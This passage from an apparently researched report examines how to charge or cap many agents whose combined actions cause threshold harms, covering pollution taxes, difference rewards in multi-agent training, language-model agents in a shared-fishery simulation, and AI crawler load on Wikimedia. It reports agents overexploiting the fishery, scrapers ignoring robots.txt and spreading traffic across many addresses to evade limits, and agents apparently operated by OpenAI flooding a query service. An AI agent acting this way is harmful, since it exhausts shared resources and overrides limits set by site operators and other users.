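The charge by degree of responsibility does better here. When ten agents are releasing, three have to hold back together to save the fish, which is worthwhile only if their releases are worth less than 10 in total, or 3.3 each. Each agent pays 3.3, so it will hold back only if its own release is worth less than that. If each release is worth 5, all ten will carry on. But seven releases are also stable, because an eighth agent that joined alone would owe 10, so the group could stay at seven even though ten would be better.

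The right charge also depends on the choice of unit in the fifth step. Suppose one company owns all ten plants. Under equal shares, it would pay the true harm of 10 for ten releases, so it would correctly choose ten if each release is worth 5 and seven if each is worth 2. Under charges by degree of responsibility, it would pay 33.3 for ten releases, so it would stop at seven even when ten is better. Shares that add up to the harm fail only when the plants decide separately.

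Copies of one model that always make the same choice are a harder case, because they can't arrange for seven to release and three to hold back. With releases worth 2, all ten releasing gives a total of 10 and none releasing gives 0. If the copies reason as one, either of the last two charges makes all of them hold back, which is the worse result. Charging each copy an equal share of the harm, which is 1, leaves it a gain of 1, so they all release.

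### Charging everyone for the total

Economists have long recognised that dividing a result fairly can conflict with giving people the right incentives. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström showed that when nobody can observe each team member's effort separately and the members divide exactly what the team produces, they generally can't all have a reason to make the best effort, because anyone who slacks off bears only part of the loss. One solution is to let the payments add up to something other than the output, for example by penalising the whole team when the output falls short.

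Kathleen Segerson applied this idea to pollution in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988). Rain washes fertiliser off many farms into the same lake, and a regulator can measure the pollution in the lake but not how much came from each farm. As the economist Karp describes it, Segerson's solution is an ambient tax, under which each polluter pays a rate on the total pollution. If each unit of pollution does the same damage, and the rate equals that damage, every farm pays for the full damage done by the last unit it adds. Because every farm pays on the total, the regulator may collect the cost of the damage many times over.

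Under an ambient tax, unlike in the last row of the table, plants pay whether or not they released anything. Suppose all ten plants owe 10 whenever the fish die. A plant that expects the other nine to release will owe 10 whatever it does, so it releases and gains 2. The stable outcomes are again seven plants releasing and all ten releasing. A fine on everyone affects a plant's choice only through that plant's but-for effect, so the original problem remains.

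A tax on the kilograms solves it. Suppose each plant pays 1.5 for every kilogram above 14 in the river. With 20 kg in the water, each plant owes 9. A plant that holds back lowers its bill by 3 and gives up only 2, so it gains by stopping even though the fish still die. The only stable number of releases is seven, at which no plant owes anything. The tax works because each surplus release adds 2 kg to the taxed total, although it kills no more fish.

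Some versions of the tax include a bonus when the total is below the target. With that bonus, each plant on the river would gain 3 by holding back, however clean the water already was. All ten would therefore hold back and lose the 14 they could have made without causing harm.

A regulator that can see which plants released could instead charge each polluter for the whole harm and split the excess equally among all ten plants. If all ten release, it collects 100, keeps 10 for the fish and returns 9 to each plant. The net payments add up to the harm, and seven releases are still the only stable outcome. Holmström's result doesn't rule this out, because he assumed that nobody could see individual effort. The drawback is that plants that hold back can profit from the death of the fish. If eight plants release, the other two receive 7 each.

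### Laboratory tests of the ambient tax

*Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon, 2007) tested an ambient tax with a bonus on groups of six people. Each person chose a number that stood for emissions, and a higher number earned them more. The maximum number was 100 for everyone in the equal groups. In the mixed groups, it was 125 for three people and 75 for the other three. Each person then paid 0.3 for every unit the group's total was above 150, or received 0.3 for every unit it was below.

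A person who chose a number below the maximum lost 0.002 times the square of the reduction. At a reduction of 75, reducing by one more unit would cost 0.3 and save 0.3 in tax, so 75 is each person's best reduction whatever the others do. If all six people reduce by 75, the total is 150. Without the tax, they would all choose their maximum and the total would be 600.

| What people knew | Average total, equal groups | Average total, mixed groups |
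|---|---|---|
| Their own payoffs only | 150.8 | 196.6 |
| Also the size of the group | 174.5 | 174.7 |
| Also everyone's payoffs | 158.4 | 170.5 |

The tax therefore produced between 90 and almost 100 percent of the intended reduction. With only three sessions for each figure, the differences between the rows are hard to interpret, and the sessions in the last row took place at a different university.

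A group can reach the right total through the wrong individual choices. Spraggon gives the example of a mixed group in which everyone chooses 25. The total is 150, but the three large polluters cut too much and the three small ones too little, so the group achieves only 88.9 percent of the possible gain. Actual groups also lost some of the gain in this way, especially mixed groups and those with less information.

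The bonus also tempts the group to cooperate and cut emissions far more than the regulator wanted, because if all six people choose zero, they earn more from the regulator than they lose. AI agents that can message each other, or that reason alike, might discover this quickly.

Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, compared a linear ambient tax with a nonlinear one. When people couldn't communicate, emissions under both taxes came close to the social optimum. Changing the level at which the tax began didn't affect average emissions, but it increased the losses from differences between individual choices.

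These results show that people respond sensibly to a charge on the total when every unit counts. The evidence is less encouraging for penalties with a second stable outcome, like the fine on all ten plants. *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2006) reviews earlier experiments in which ambient policies were significantly less efficient when nobody cutting pollution was also a stable outcome.

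The same trap appears in a gentler policy that Segerson and Wu (2006) proposed, in which polluters can meet a target voluntarily and the tax begins only if they fail. A firm that expects the others to do nothing usually can't meet the target alone, so it has no reason to try. Segerson and Wu suggest also taxing the firms for the period in which they failed. Suter and colleagues (2006) instead propose setting the level at which the later tax begins according to how badly the group missed the target. Each firm's effort then lowers its future bill even if the group fails.

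Charges on the total also exist outside the laboratory. Farmers in part of the Florida Everglades get a tax break if phosphorus in the water falls by more than 25 percent.

### Training agents on their but-for effect

When the penalty is a number in an AI agent's training signal, nobody has to collect or refund it. An engineer can penalise each of ten agents for the whole harm without having to find 100 units of money. The penalty can still create too weak an incentive or deter too much.

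Engineers who train teams of agents often start with a shared reward, which gives every agent the team's score. An agent that did nothing useful gets the same reward as one that saved the day, so it learns slowly. The difference reward gives each agent a score of its own:

difference reward = G − G without this agent's action

where G is the team's score. If G is the negative of a harm, the difference reward is simply the but-for effect with a minus sign.

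The main advantage of the difference reward, as Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, is that its second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises the agent's own score also raises the team's. They also note that choosing a default action to replace the real one can be problematic, which is the baseline problem again. A variant called the aristocrat utility avoids this by subtracting the average score over all the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often it takes each one. That is reasonable for training but poor for assigning blame, because an agent that always releases its waste would score 0 for doing so.

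In the river, let G be the value of the releases minus the value of any dead fish. When all ten agents release, G is 10. If one holds back, G is 8, so the difference reward for releasing is +2 and training encourages it. If a second agent also held back, G would fall to 6, but if a third did too, G would rise to 14. Castellini and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, their training method reaches a local optimum, meaning a point that small changes can't improve. Ten releases is such a point, even though G is higher with seven.

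Some randomness in the agents' behaviour can get them out of this. If each of the other nine releases with probability p, an agent's expected but-for harm is 10 times its chance of being pivotal, as calculated in the second step. This exceeds the gain of 2 only if p is between about 0.64 and 0.89. Agents that start by choosing at random, with p at 0.5, will release more often until p reaches the bottom of that range, where the expected penalty starts to exceed the gain. Agents that start at 0.95 will release more often until they always release, and will continue to do so.

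### A wildfire that can be replayed

To calculate a difference reward, the trainer needs to know what would have happened without the agent. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents a simulator, FLARE, that can compute this. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent chooses a move and a way to fight the fire, such as wetting cells or clearing a firebreak.

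The simulator can save any moment and replay the next step with one agent's firefighting removed. The extra burning in the replay is that agent's difference reward. Both runs use the same random events, so chance differences between them aren't counted as the agent's contribution. In a test with an earlier version of the rules, using separate random events for the two runs made the variance of the scores 934 times larger. It also made 46.9 percent of the scores negative, although firefighting in FLARE can never increase the burning. Simulation estimates of but-for harm should therefore use matched random events.

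Moghaddasi trained the agents with four signals, running each signal from eight random starting points (seeds), and tested them on thirty new fires. The burn score is how long each cell burned, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

| Training signal | What an agent gets credit for | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The whole team's result | 26.6% |
| Local reward | Each cell it treats on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
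| Difference reward | The burning that its own work prevents in that step | 20.9% |
| Learned credit | A neural network's estimate of its effect | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of runs. It also beat them under two rule changes, which made ground crews carry their own water and let firebreaks start from burned ground. With both changes, the burn score was 11.3 percent for the difference reward, 21.2 percent for the shared reward and 17.5 percent for the local reward.

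Two agents that treat the same cells in the same way both get a difference reward of 0, even if the treatment stopped the fire there. This is version (a) of the river with a benefit in place of a harm. The zero does little damage in FLARE, because an agent that earns nothing for repeating a teammate's work has a reason to go and fight the fire elsewhere. The local reward pays both agents, and it did worse. (It also pays for work near the fire that saves nothing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duplicates.)

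With harms, a zero gives the wrong incentive, because an agent that repeats another's pollution and receives no penalty has no reason to stop. The success of difference rewards at firefighting is therefore weak evidence of how well they would protect the fish.

FLARE's reward covers only one time step, so an agent gets no reward for a firebreak that stops the fire ten time steps later. A penalty built this way would miss slow harms like the fishery collapse described in the first step of this report.

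### When a network estimates the credit

Most real systems can't go back to an earlier moment and try again. A common substitute is a critic, a neural network that learns to predict the team's future score from the situation and the agents' actions. The best-known method that uses a critic is COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). It takes the critic's prediction for the action an agent chose and subtracts the average prediction for all the actions the agent could have chosen.

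Moghaddasi checked four such critics by replaying each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire. The critics' predictions accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in the team's results. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large when each action had 16 replays, and 20 to 42 times too large at earlier moments with 64 replays. The ratio rose because more replays left less noise in the measured credit.

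The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases checked for each critic, all 20 actions gave equal results in every replay, but the critic still gave some of them more credit than others. A penalty that relied on such a critic could punish an agent for choosing one action over another when the choice made no difference.

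The likely reason is that a critic is trained only on the result of the action the agent took, so many different estimates for the other 19 fit the same good predictions. Accurate predictions of total harm therefore do not show that a model can estimate how much harm each agent caused.

Predicting only the team's immediate reward may help, because that is an ordinary fitting problem, whereas the correct prediction of all future rewards changes as the agents learn. Castellini and colleagues train a network to predict the immediate reward for each combination of actions, and calculate the difference reward from that. They report significantly better results than other methods, particularly with more agents.

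For teams of language models, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) goes back to direct comparison. It removes one agent, keeps the others fixed and checks how the joint result changes. This takes only a few extra evaluations per prompt, far fewer than computing a Shapley share. But if two agents would each have reached the right answer alone, removing either changes nothing, so neither gets credit.

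### Imagined copies of an agent

Removing one agent can also change nothing because there are too few agents to have an effect. Suppose three robots have to observe the same rock before the observation counts. The first to arrive is doing the right thing, but its difference reward is 0, since the team's score is 0 with or without it. The robots learn nothing until three of them happen to reach the same rock at the same time.

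Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, handle this by adding imaginary copies of the agent. With n copies, the reward is

(G with n extra copies − G) / n

If the rock is worth 12 and needs three robots but only one is there, adding one copy of that robot achieves nothing. Adding two completes the group and earns the robot 12/2 = 6. If the rock needed six robots, it would take five copies, and the robot would earn 12/5 = 2.4. The robot therefore earns something for a useful first step, and more when the group is closer to complete.

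The method first compares the ordinary difference reward with the reward for a full set of copies. If the full set gives a higher reward, the method adds copies one at a time until the reward rises. Otherwise it uses the difference reward.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 simulated robots and ten points to observe, each needing three robots in one experiment and six in another. They also tried teams of nine robots of different types with 15 points. D++ outperformed both the shared reward and the ordinary difference reward, which did worse as each point needed more robots.

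Identical copies don't help if the missing partner has to be of another type. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, 2019), each agent learned which types of partner to imagine, and this beat choosing them at random by more than 40 percent. The choice of imaginary partners can also steer what the agents learn. *The Power of Suggestion*, by Zerbel and Tumer, proposes a supervisor that offers useless imaginary partners to an agent whose job needs five more helpers, and useful ones to an agent whose job needs only two. This draws the team toward the job it is more likely to finish.

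D++ helps when there are too few contributions to reach the threshold, but Zerbel and Tumer note that it gives no guidance once enough agents have joined. In the river case, the fish die because there are too many releases, and adding imaginary polluters once all the fish are dead changes nothing. With only seven releases, one imaginary copy would kill the fish, so under a penalty based on D++, each of the seven agents would lose 10 for a harm that didn't happen.

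### Removing several agents at once

Zerbel and Tumer point out that setting n to −1 gives the ordinary difference reward, because adding minus one copy of an agent means removing it. To adapt the formula to surplus harm, we can continue to −2 and −3, removing the agent together with one or two others and dividing by the number removed. We stop when the result changes, for better or worse, by more than the lost value of the releases.

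When all ten agents release, removing one or two saves no fish. Removing three raises G from 10 to 14, so each agent's reward for releasing is (10 − 14)/3, or −1.33. That equals its gain of 2 minus 3.33, the charge by degree of responsibility. The rewards with nine releases (−3) and eight releases (−8) also match the table. The charge that worked in the payoff example is therefore a small extension of a method engineers already use.

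The extension gives up the guarantee that an agent which improves its own score also improves the team's. If the other nine agents never change, an agent that stops releasing raises its own score from −1.33 to 0 but lowers the team's from 10 to 8. The signal makes sense only when all the agents are learning from it. When the agents differ, the trainer also has to do the slow search described in the fourth step to find the smallest group.

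### Signs of a badly built penalty

A designer can find several faults before deploying a penalty by trying it on a small example with a known answer, like the river.

- The charges add up to almost nothing while the harm continues. To notice this, the designer has to measure the harm separately.
- One more release lowers the bills of the agents already releasing. Under the but-for charge, eight agents owe 10 each, and a ninth release cancels all eight bills. They would do well to pay someone to pollute. The charge by degree of responsibility has a milder form of this fault, because a ninth release halves their bills.
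- An owner's bill changes when it reorganises its agents without changing its waste. Under the whole-harm charge, one plant that releases 20 kg owes 10, but ten agents that release 2 kg each owe 100.
- Training that starts with every agent releasing ends somewhere different from training that starts with none. The penalty then has a second stable outcome, which the agents could fall into after deployment.
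- All the agents hold back when some releases would have been harmless. In the river, a penalty that produces no releases at all has wasted 14 units of value, more than the fish are worth.

None of the charges in the river example passes all of these checks. Under equal shares, an extra release can't cancel anyone's whole bill, and an owner pays the same however it divides its plants, but the fish still die. The tax on kilograms above 14 saves the fish and raises everyone's bill when anyone pollutes more, but a company that divides one plant into ten has to pay the tax ten times unless the regulator counts them as one.

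It is unclear whether anyone has tested a published impact penalty on an overdetermined harm. Armstrong and Levinstein supported theirs with arguments and thought experiments. The experiments with FLARE and D++ trained teams to do useful work, where a redundant agent can help somewhere else. *Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons using Reward Shaping* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2016) addresses a closer problem, since users of a shared resource often take more than enough between them to ruin it. However, its method is reward shaping, which is not the same as penalising impact.

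A direct test would take little compute. Ten simple learning agents could play the river game under each of the four charges, starting once with none of them releasing and once with all ten releasing. The experimenter would vary the lethal dose to change the size of the surplus. If the calculations above are right, agents trained on a but-for penalty will keep killing the fish whenever all ten start out releasing.

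## The alternative: limit the total instead of attributing shares

A regulator that only wants to keep the fish alive can limit the total pollutant in the river and give each plant an allowance within that limit. If a plant with an allowance of 1.4 kg releases 2 kg, it is 0.6 kg over, whatever the other plants do and whether or not any fish die. The regulator doesn't need to know which agent killed the fish or what would have happened if that plant had released less.

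The procedure has four parts:

1. Estimate the threshold, and how uncertain the estimate is.
2. Choose a margin, which is the distance between the limit and the estimated threshold.
3. Divide the limit into allowances.
4. Monitor the total, and stop further releases before it passes the limit.

### Setting a limit for the river

Suppose, as in the sixth step, that each 2 kg release is worth 2 to the plant that makes it and the fish are worth 10. If the regulator knows that the lethal dose is 15 kg, it can allow seven releases, for a net gain of 14. Now suppose it knows only that the lethal dose is between 12 and 18 kg, with every value equally likely.

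| Releases allowed | Total | Chance that the fish die | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 kg | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 kg | 0 | 12 |
| 7 | 14 kg | 1/3 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 16 kg | 2/3 | 9.3 |
| 9 | 18 kg | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 kg | 1 | 10 |

The best limit is now six releases. A seventh would gain 2 but add a one in three chance of losing 10.

More uncertainty doesn't always call for a lower limit. If the lethal dose could be anything from 5 to 25 kg, each release adds at most a 1 in 10 chance of killing the fish. With the fish worth 10, that is an expected loss of at most 1, which is less than the 2 gained from each release. The best choice is to allow all ten releases, for an expected net gain of 12.5. If the fish are worth 30 and the uncertainty is the same, the best limit is three releases. The regulator therefore has to estimate the value of what it is protecting as well as the threshold.

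The limit is easy to divide if the plants can partly close their valves, because ten plants can share 14 kg at 1.4 kg each. If each plant must release all of its waste or none, the regulator can issue only seven permits for the ten plants. It can draw lots, rotate the permits or sell them. If it lets the plants trade, the permits should end up with the plants that would pay the most to treat their waste.

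Trading is safe only if a kilogram from one plant does the same damage as a kilogram from another. For example, if five of the plants are on a different river, a trade between the rivers could kill the fish in one and leave the other cleaner than it needs to be. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed allowances can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes.

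### When a limit does better than a price

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Weitzman asked whether a regulator should set a price and let firms choose their quantities, or set the quantities directly. If the regulator has full information, and costs and benefits have a standard shape, the two are equivalent, because for every quantity there is a price that leads firms to choose it. If the regulator is unsure of the firms' costs, the two differ, because a price leaves the total quantity uncertain and a fixed quantity leaves the cost uncertain.

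Suppose the ten plants' savings from releasing their waste range from 0.5 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and the lethal dose is 15 kg. With a charge of 1.75 per release, only the seven plants that save 2 or more release. But if the regulator has underestimated every saving by 0.5, eight plants release and the fish die. The net gain is then 20, compared with 28 if only the seven plants with the largest savings had released. If the regulator has overestimated every saving by 0.5, only six plants release, and the gain is 1.5 less than with seven. Issuing seven tradable permits gives the best result in all three cases.

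A higher charge of 2.25 would save the fish in all three cases, but in two of them it would also prevent harmless releases.

When the costs and benefits are smooth, the advantage of a price over a quantity in Weitzman's analysis is approximately

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost of cutting pollution, c is how steeply that cost rises as firms cut more, and b is how steeply the marginal benefit falls. A quantity limit does better if b is larger than c. Near a threshold, the benefit of one more cut drops from very large to nothing within a few kilograms, so the limit has the advantage. If every tonne does the same damage, b is 0 and a price does better.

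The formula isn't exact for a sudden jump, but Weitzman illustrates the same point with an extreme example. An emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply some of them is better than announcing a price and waiting to see how many planes arrive, because too few would be a disaster. The orders are still wasteful, since some airlines could provide extra flights more cheaply than others.

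He also observes that private companies almost never manage their own divisions by setting internal prices and letting each division maximise its profit. A company that runs a thousand agents could likewise cap the agents' total directly.

A limit can fail if it applies to the wrong quantity. The harm from fishing depends on how many fish are left, so a limit on the catch protects them only if the regulator has counted the stock correctly. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that Weitzman later found that taxes do better than tradable fishing quotas when the regulator has imperfect information about how the fish stock reproduces. Suppose a regulator allows a catch of 50 because it believes a lake holds 100 fish, but the lake holds only 60. Boats that use the whole quota leave 10 fish. Under a tax on each fish caught, they would stop earlier if catching the remaining fish became too expensive.

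### Can groups keep to a limit themselves?

If nobody enforces the limit, the agents have to restrain themselves. In 2008, Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups of six people could do this. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the game, each player started with €40, and the group had to put €120 into a common fund over ten rounds. In each round a player could give €0, €2 or €4. If the group reached the target, the players kept whatever they hadn't given. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

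Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, compared with one of ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent.

The failures at 10 percent were sensible. Players who each give a fair share of €20 are certain to keep the other €20, but players who give nothing keep €36 on average. At 90 percent, players who give nothing keep only €4 on average, so the groups that failed would have done better if everyone had given a fair share. But a player who expects the others to give nothing should also give nothing, because one player's €40 can't cover the €120. The second stable outcome in the sixth step is the same kind of trap.

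*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that most groups missed the target by a small margin. That is about the worst way to fail, because the players had contributed nearly enough to reach it and still faced the loss.

The players in that game knew the target. In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg ran a similar game with groups of ten, who needed either exactly 150 tokens or an unknown number between 100 and 200. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this research and reports that groups that know the threshold can coordinate well enough to stay on the safe side of it. When the threshold is uncertain, coordination collapses and the loss is "all but guaranteed", although people still cooperate more than they do with no threshold at all.

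A variation on the €120 game shows why. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anything from €80 to €160, the risk of loss is 90 percent, and each of the six players has given €20. One more euro raises the chance of success by 1/80, which is worth about €0.23 to the player who gives it and €1.35 to the whole group, so giving it benefits the group but leaves the giver worse off. But if the target is known to be €120, a player who gives the last euro needed saves €18 on average.

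A regulator might therefore announce a firm limit of 12 kg even though it doesn't know the lethal dose. But the announcement alone wouldn't recreate the known threshold from the experiments, because everyone can work out that a seventh release would probably kill nothing. The regulator also has to impose a consequence at 12 kg, such as a fine or closing a valve.

In another game of this type, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages about mood and expectations also improved outcomes for human players. The messages kept cooperative players from giving up when the group had fallen behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

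### Language-model agents in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test on AI agents. In the simulation, GovSim, five copies of one language model share a lake where the fish regrow as in the first step's fishery, up to 100 tons. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left, and nobody enforces the sustainable catch. Two other versions, with a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

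Each model played every version five times. The table shows how many of the 15 games lasted the full 12 months.

| Model | Games that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 months |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 months |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 months |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 months |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 each | 1.0 to 1.8 months |

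Most of the eight used up the resource in the first month. The agents that did better used the conversations to set themselves quotas, usually at or below the sustainable level. Without the conversations, overuse rose by 22 percent. Only about 1 percent of what the agents wrote fell into a category covering both excuses and punishments, so they agreed on limits but did little to enforce them.

Piatti and colleagues also added text meant to make the agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. This raised average survival by four months and each agent's total catch by 29 units. But the text also gave the agents a specific limit and said the resource would shrink if everyone took more than that, so part of the improvement may have come from knowing the limit rather than from moral reasoning. Models asked to choose a catch on their own picked a sustainable amount at most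 30 percent of the time, which suggests that many had trouble working out the limit.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the main experiments and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. In its experiments, large models could sustain the resource with or without the added text, but small ones failed without it.

Greater ability doesn't guarantee restraint, though. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) used a different game, in which agents contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish or reward each other. OpenAI's o1 models, trained to reason at length before answering, had much more trouble cooperating than some conventional models. Much stronger models were in use by late 2026, so these older survival rates are a poor guide to how the newer models would treat the lake.

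### AI crawlers on Wikimedia's servers

AI companies use crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages, for example to collect training data. One more request adds almost no load to a website, but enough of them can slow the site down or take it offline.

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, describe the load on the servers of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media rose by 50 percent, mostly because of automated programs (bots). Bots made about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. On these figures, a bot's page view produced about three and a half times as much of this traffic as a person's.

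The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres close to its readers. People tend to want the same pages, so a nearby copy usually exists. Crawlers also fetch pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests have to travel to a core data centre. A limit on the number of requests would count both kinds equally, so it would miss much of the difference in load.

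The growth in scraping also left Wikimedia less room for surges in human traffic, which its systems were built to handle. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate that network traffic doubled from its normal level. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

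Later measurements suggest that the load is changing as well as growing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which crawling triggered by a user's action, such as a question to a chatbot, grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites an experiment in which the share of requests that a cache couldn't answer doubled when AI programs made a quarter of the requests, and tripled when they made all of them. The first quarter of AI traffic raised this miss rate as much as the other three quarters together, so one crawler's but-for effect on it would shrink as others joined.

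### How well limits on crawlers have worked

The oldest limit is a request that website owners make in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages they want crawlers to avoid. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the server does nothing to enforce it. By May 2025, 60 percent of the reputable news sites studied in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) disallowed at least one AI crawler. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites findings that scrapers comply less as the rules become stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely check the file.

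Enforced limits have done more. By March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation was blocking or slowing about 25 percent of all automated requests, up to billions a day, according to its report *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026). The foundation also began to limit requests through its programming interfaces, with higher limits for users who identify themselves more strongly.

But limiting each user doesn't limit the total. Wikimedia's policy in April 2025 asked anyone downloading media files to use at most two connections and 25 megabits per second. A thousand programs that each obey it can together use 25 gigabits per second. Some operators get around per-user limits by paying for access to people's home and mobile connections, which can spread one crawler across a vast number of addresses so that each accounts for only a small share of the traffic.

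Small sites have fewer defences. *updates ai scrapers and resilience* (2025), from the museum-collection host museum-digital, calls blocking futile because scrapers keep changing addresses and look like ordinary browsers. The host pays for its servers by time, so the extra traffic doesn't raise its bill.

Limits also affect people who cause no trouble. PMG (2026), a volunteer who had recommended several tools for describing Wikimedia's images, complained that all of them had since become heavily rate-limited. When the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from a large public database, falls behind under heavy load, Wikimedia signals editing bots to slow down. An engineer explains in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* (2026) that this slows the bots that respect the signal, so they can lose out to scrapers that ignore it.

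Some of the scraping might have been avoidable. A reader of the post by Mueller and colleagues objected that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to download the files one by one. Downloading 144 million files at 25 megabits per second would take almost six years, assuming an average size of 4 megabytes. Mueller replied that companies also scrape material that Wikimedia offers in bulk, probably because they prefer a tool that works on every site.

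### Someone has to see the total

To enforce a limit, someone has to measure the total while there is still time to act. On 7 May 2026, scrapers overloaded the Wikidata Query Service. The engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), shows that they imposed strict limits the next day, based on a sample of 1 in 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites. The outage continued over the weekend. On Monday, the engineers checked the service's own detailed logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. Once they limited it, failures fell to their normal level.

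That scraper's but-for effect was large by Monday, mainly because the service had already restricted the others. If the others had still been running at full speed, stopping this one might have changed little.

Identifying who is behind the traffic is harder still. The Wikimedia Foundation's *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), an Arabic post on new trends in Wikipedia use, reports that the Foundation had to recount its traffic for March to August 2025. Bots built to avoid detection had produced much of an apparent rise in human readers. After the recount, human page views were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024.

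The companies may not know either. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, say that big companies don't always have a view of their own traffic, and that several teams in one company may fetch the same data. They also warn that any robot can claim to be another, so a block aimed at one can hit the wrong user. It is also not settled when an agent must identify itself. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a dispute between a retailer and the developer of a shopping agent that didn't announce itself to the site. In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted the retailer's preliminary injunction.

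### Newcomers and responsibility

A fixed limit also makes it hard to accommodate newcomers. If an eleventh plant opens on the river, an equal share of the 14 kg limit falls from 1.4 kg to about 1.27 kg. The existing operators will object to that, but refusing the newcomer a share rewards whoever polluted first. Basing allowances on past releases is worse, because operators who expect this have a reason to pollute more now. The regulator can reserve part of the limit for new plants, but that part goes unused until one needs it.

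Newcomers can also undermine a limit that rests only on agreement. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish their habits for three months, then added a fifth whose only goal was to maximise its own profit. The share of games that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 percent. In some games, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Finally, a limit on the total doesn't determine who is responsible once the agents have exceeded it. If the gauge shows 20 kg and the plants have no allowances, the regulator has to return to the third and fourth steps. This is easier if each of the ten plants has an allowance of 1.4 kg. If six release 1.4 kg each and four release 3 kg each, the total is 20.4 kg, and the regulator can fine the four for being 1.6 kg over without deciding whether any one of them was pivotal. But if all ten keep to 1.4 kg and the fish still die because the true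 threshold was 13 kg, no plant broke a rule, and responsibility falls more naturally on whoever set the limit.

The May outage shows that a breach can reveal little about responsibility. Five months later, the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI "rogue" agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reported that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, and that this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage. OpenAI told Reuters that it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reported that OpenAI had not independently verified that its agents played a part. The engineers had ended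 the outage in May without knowing who operated the agents, but anyone who wants OpenAI to pay for it still has to establish what its agents contributed.
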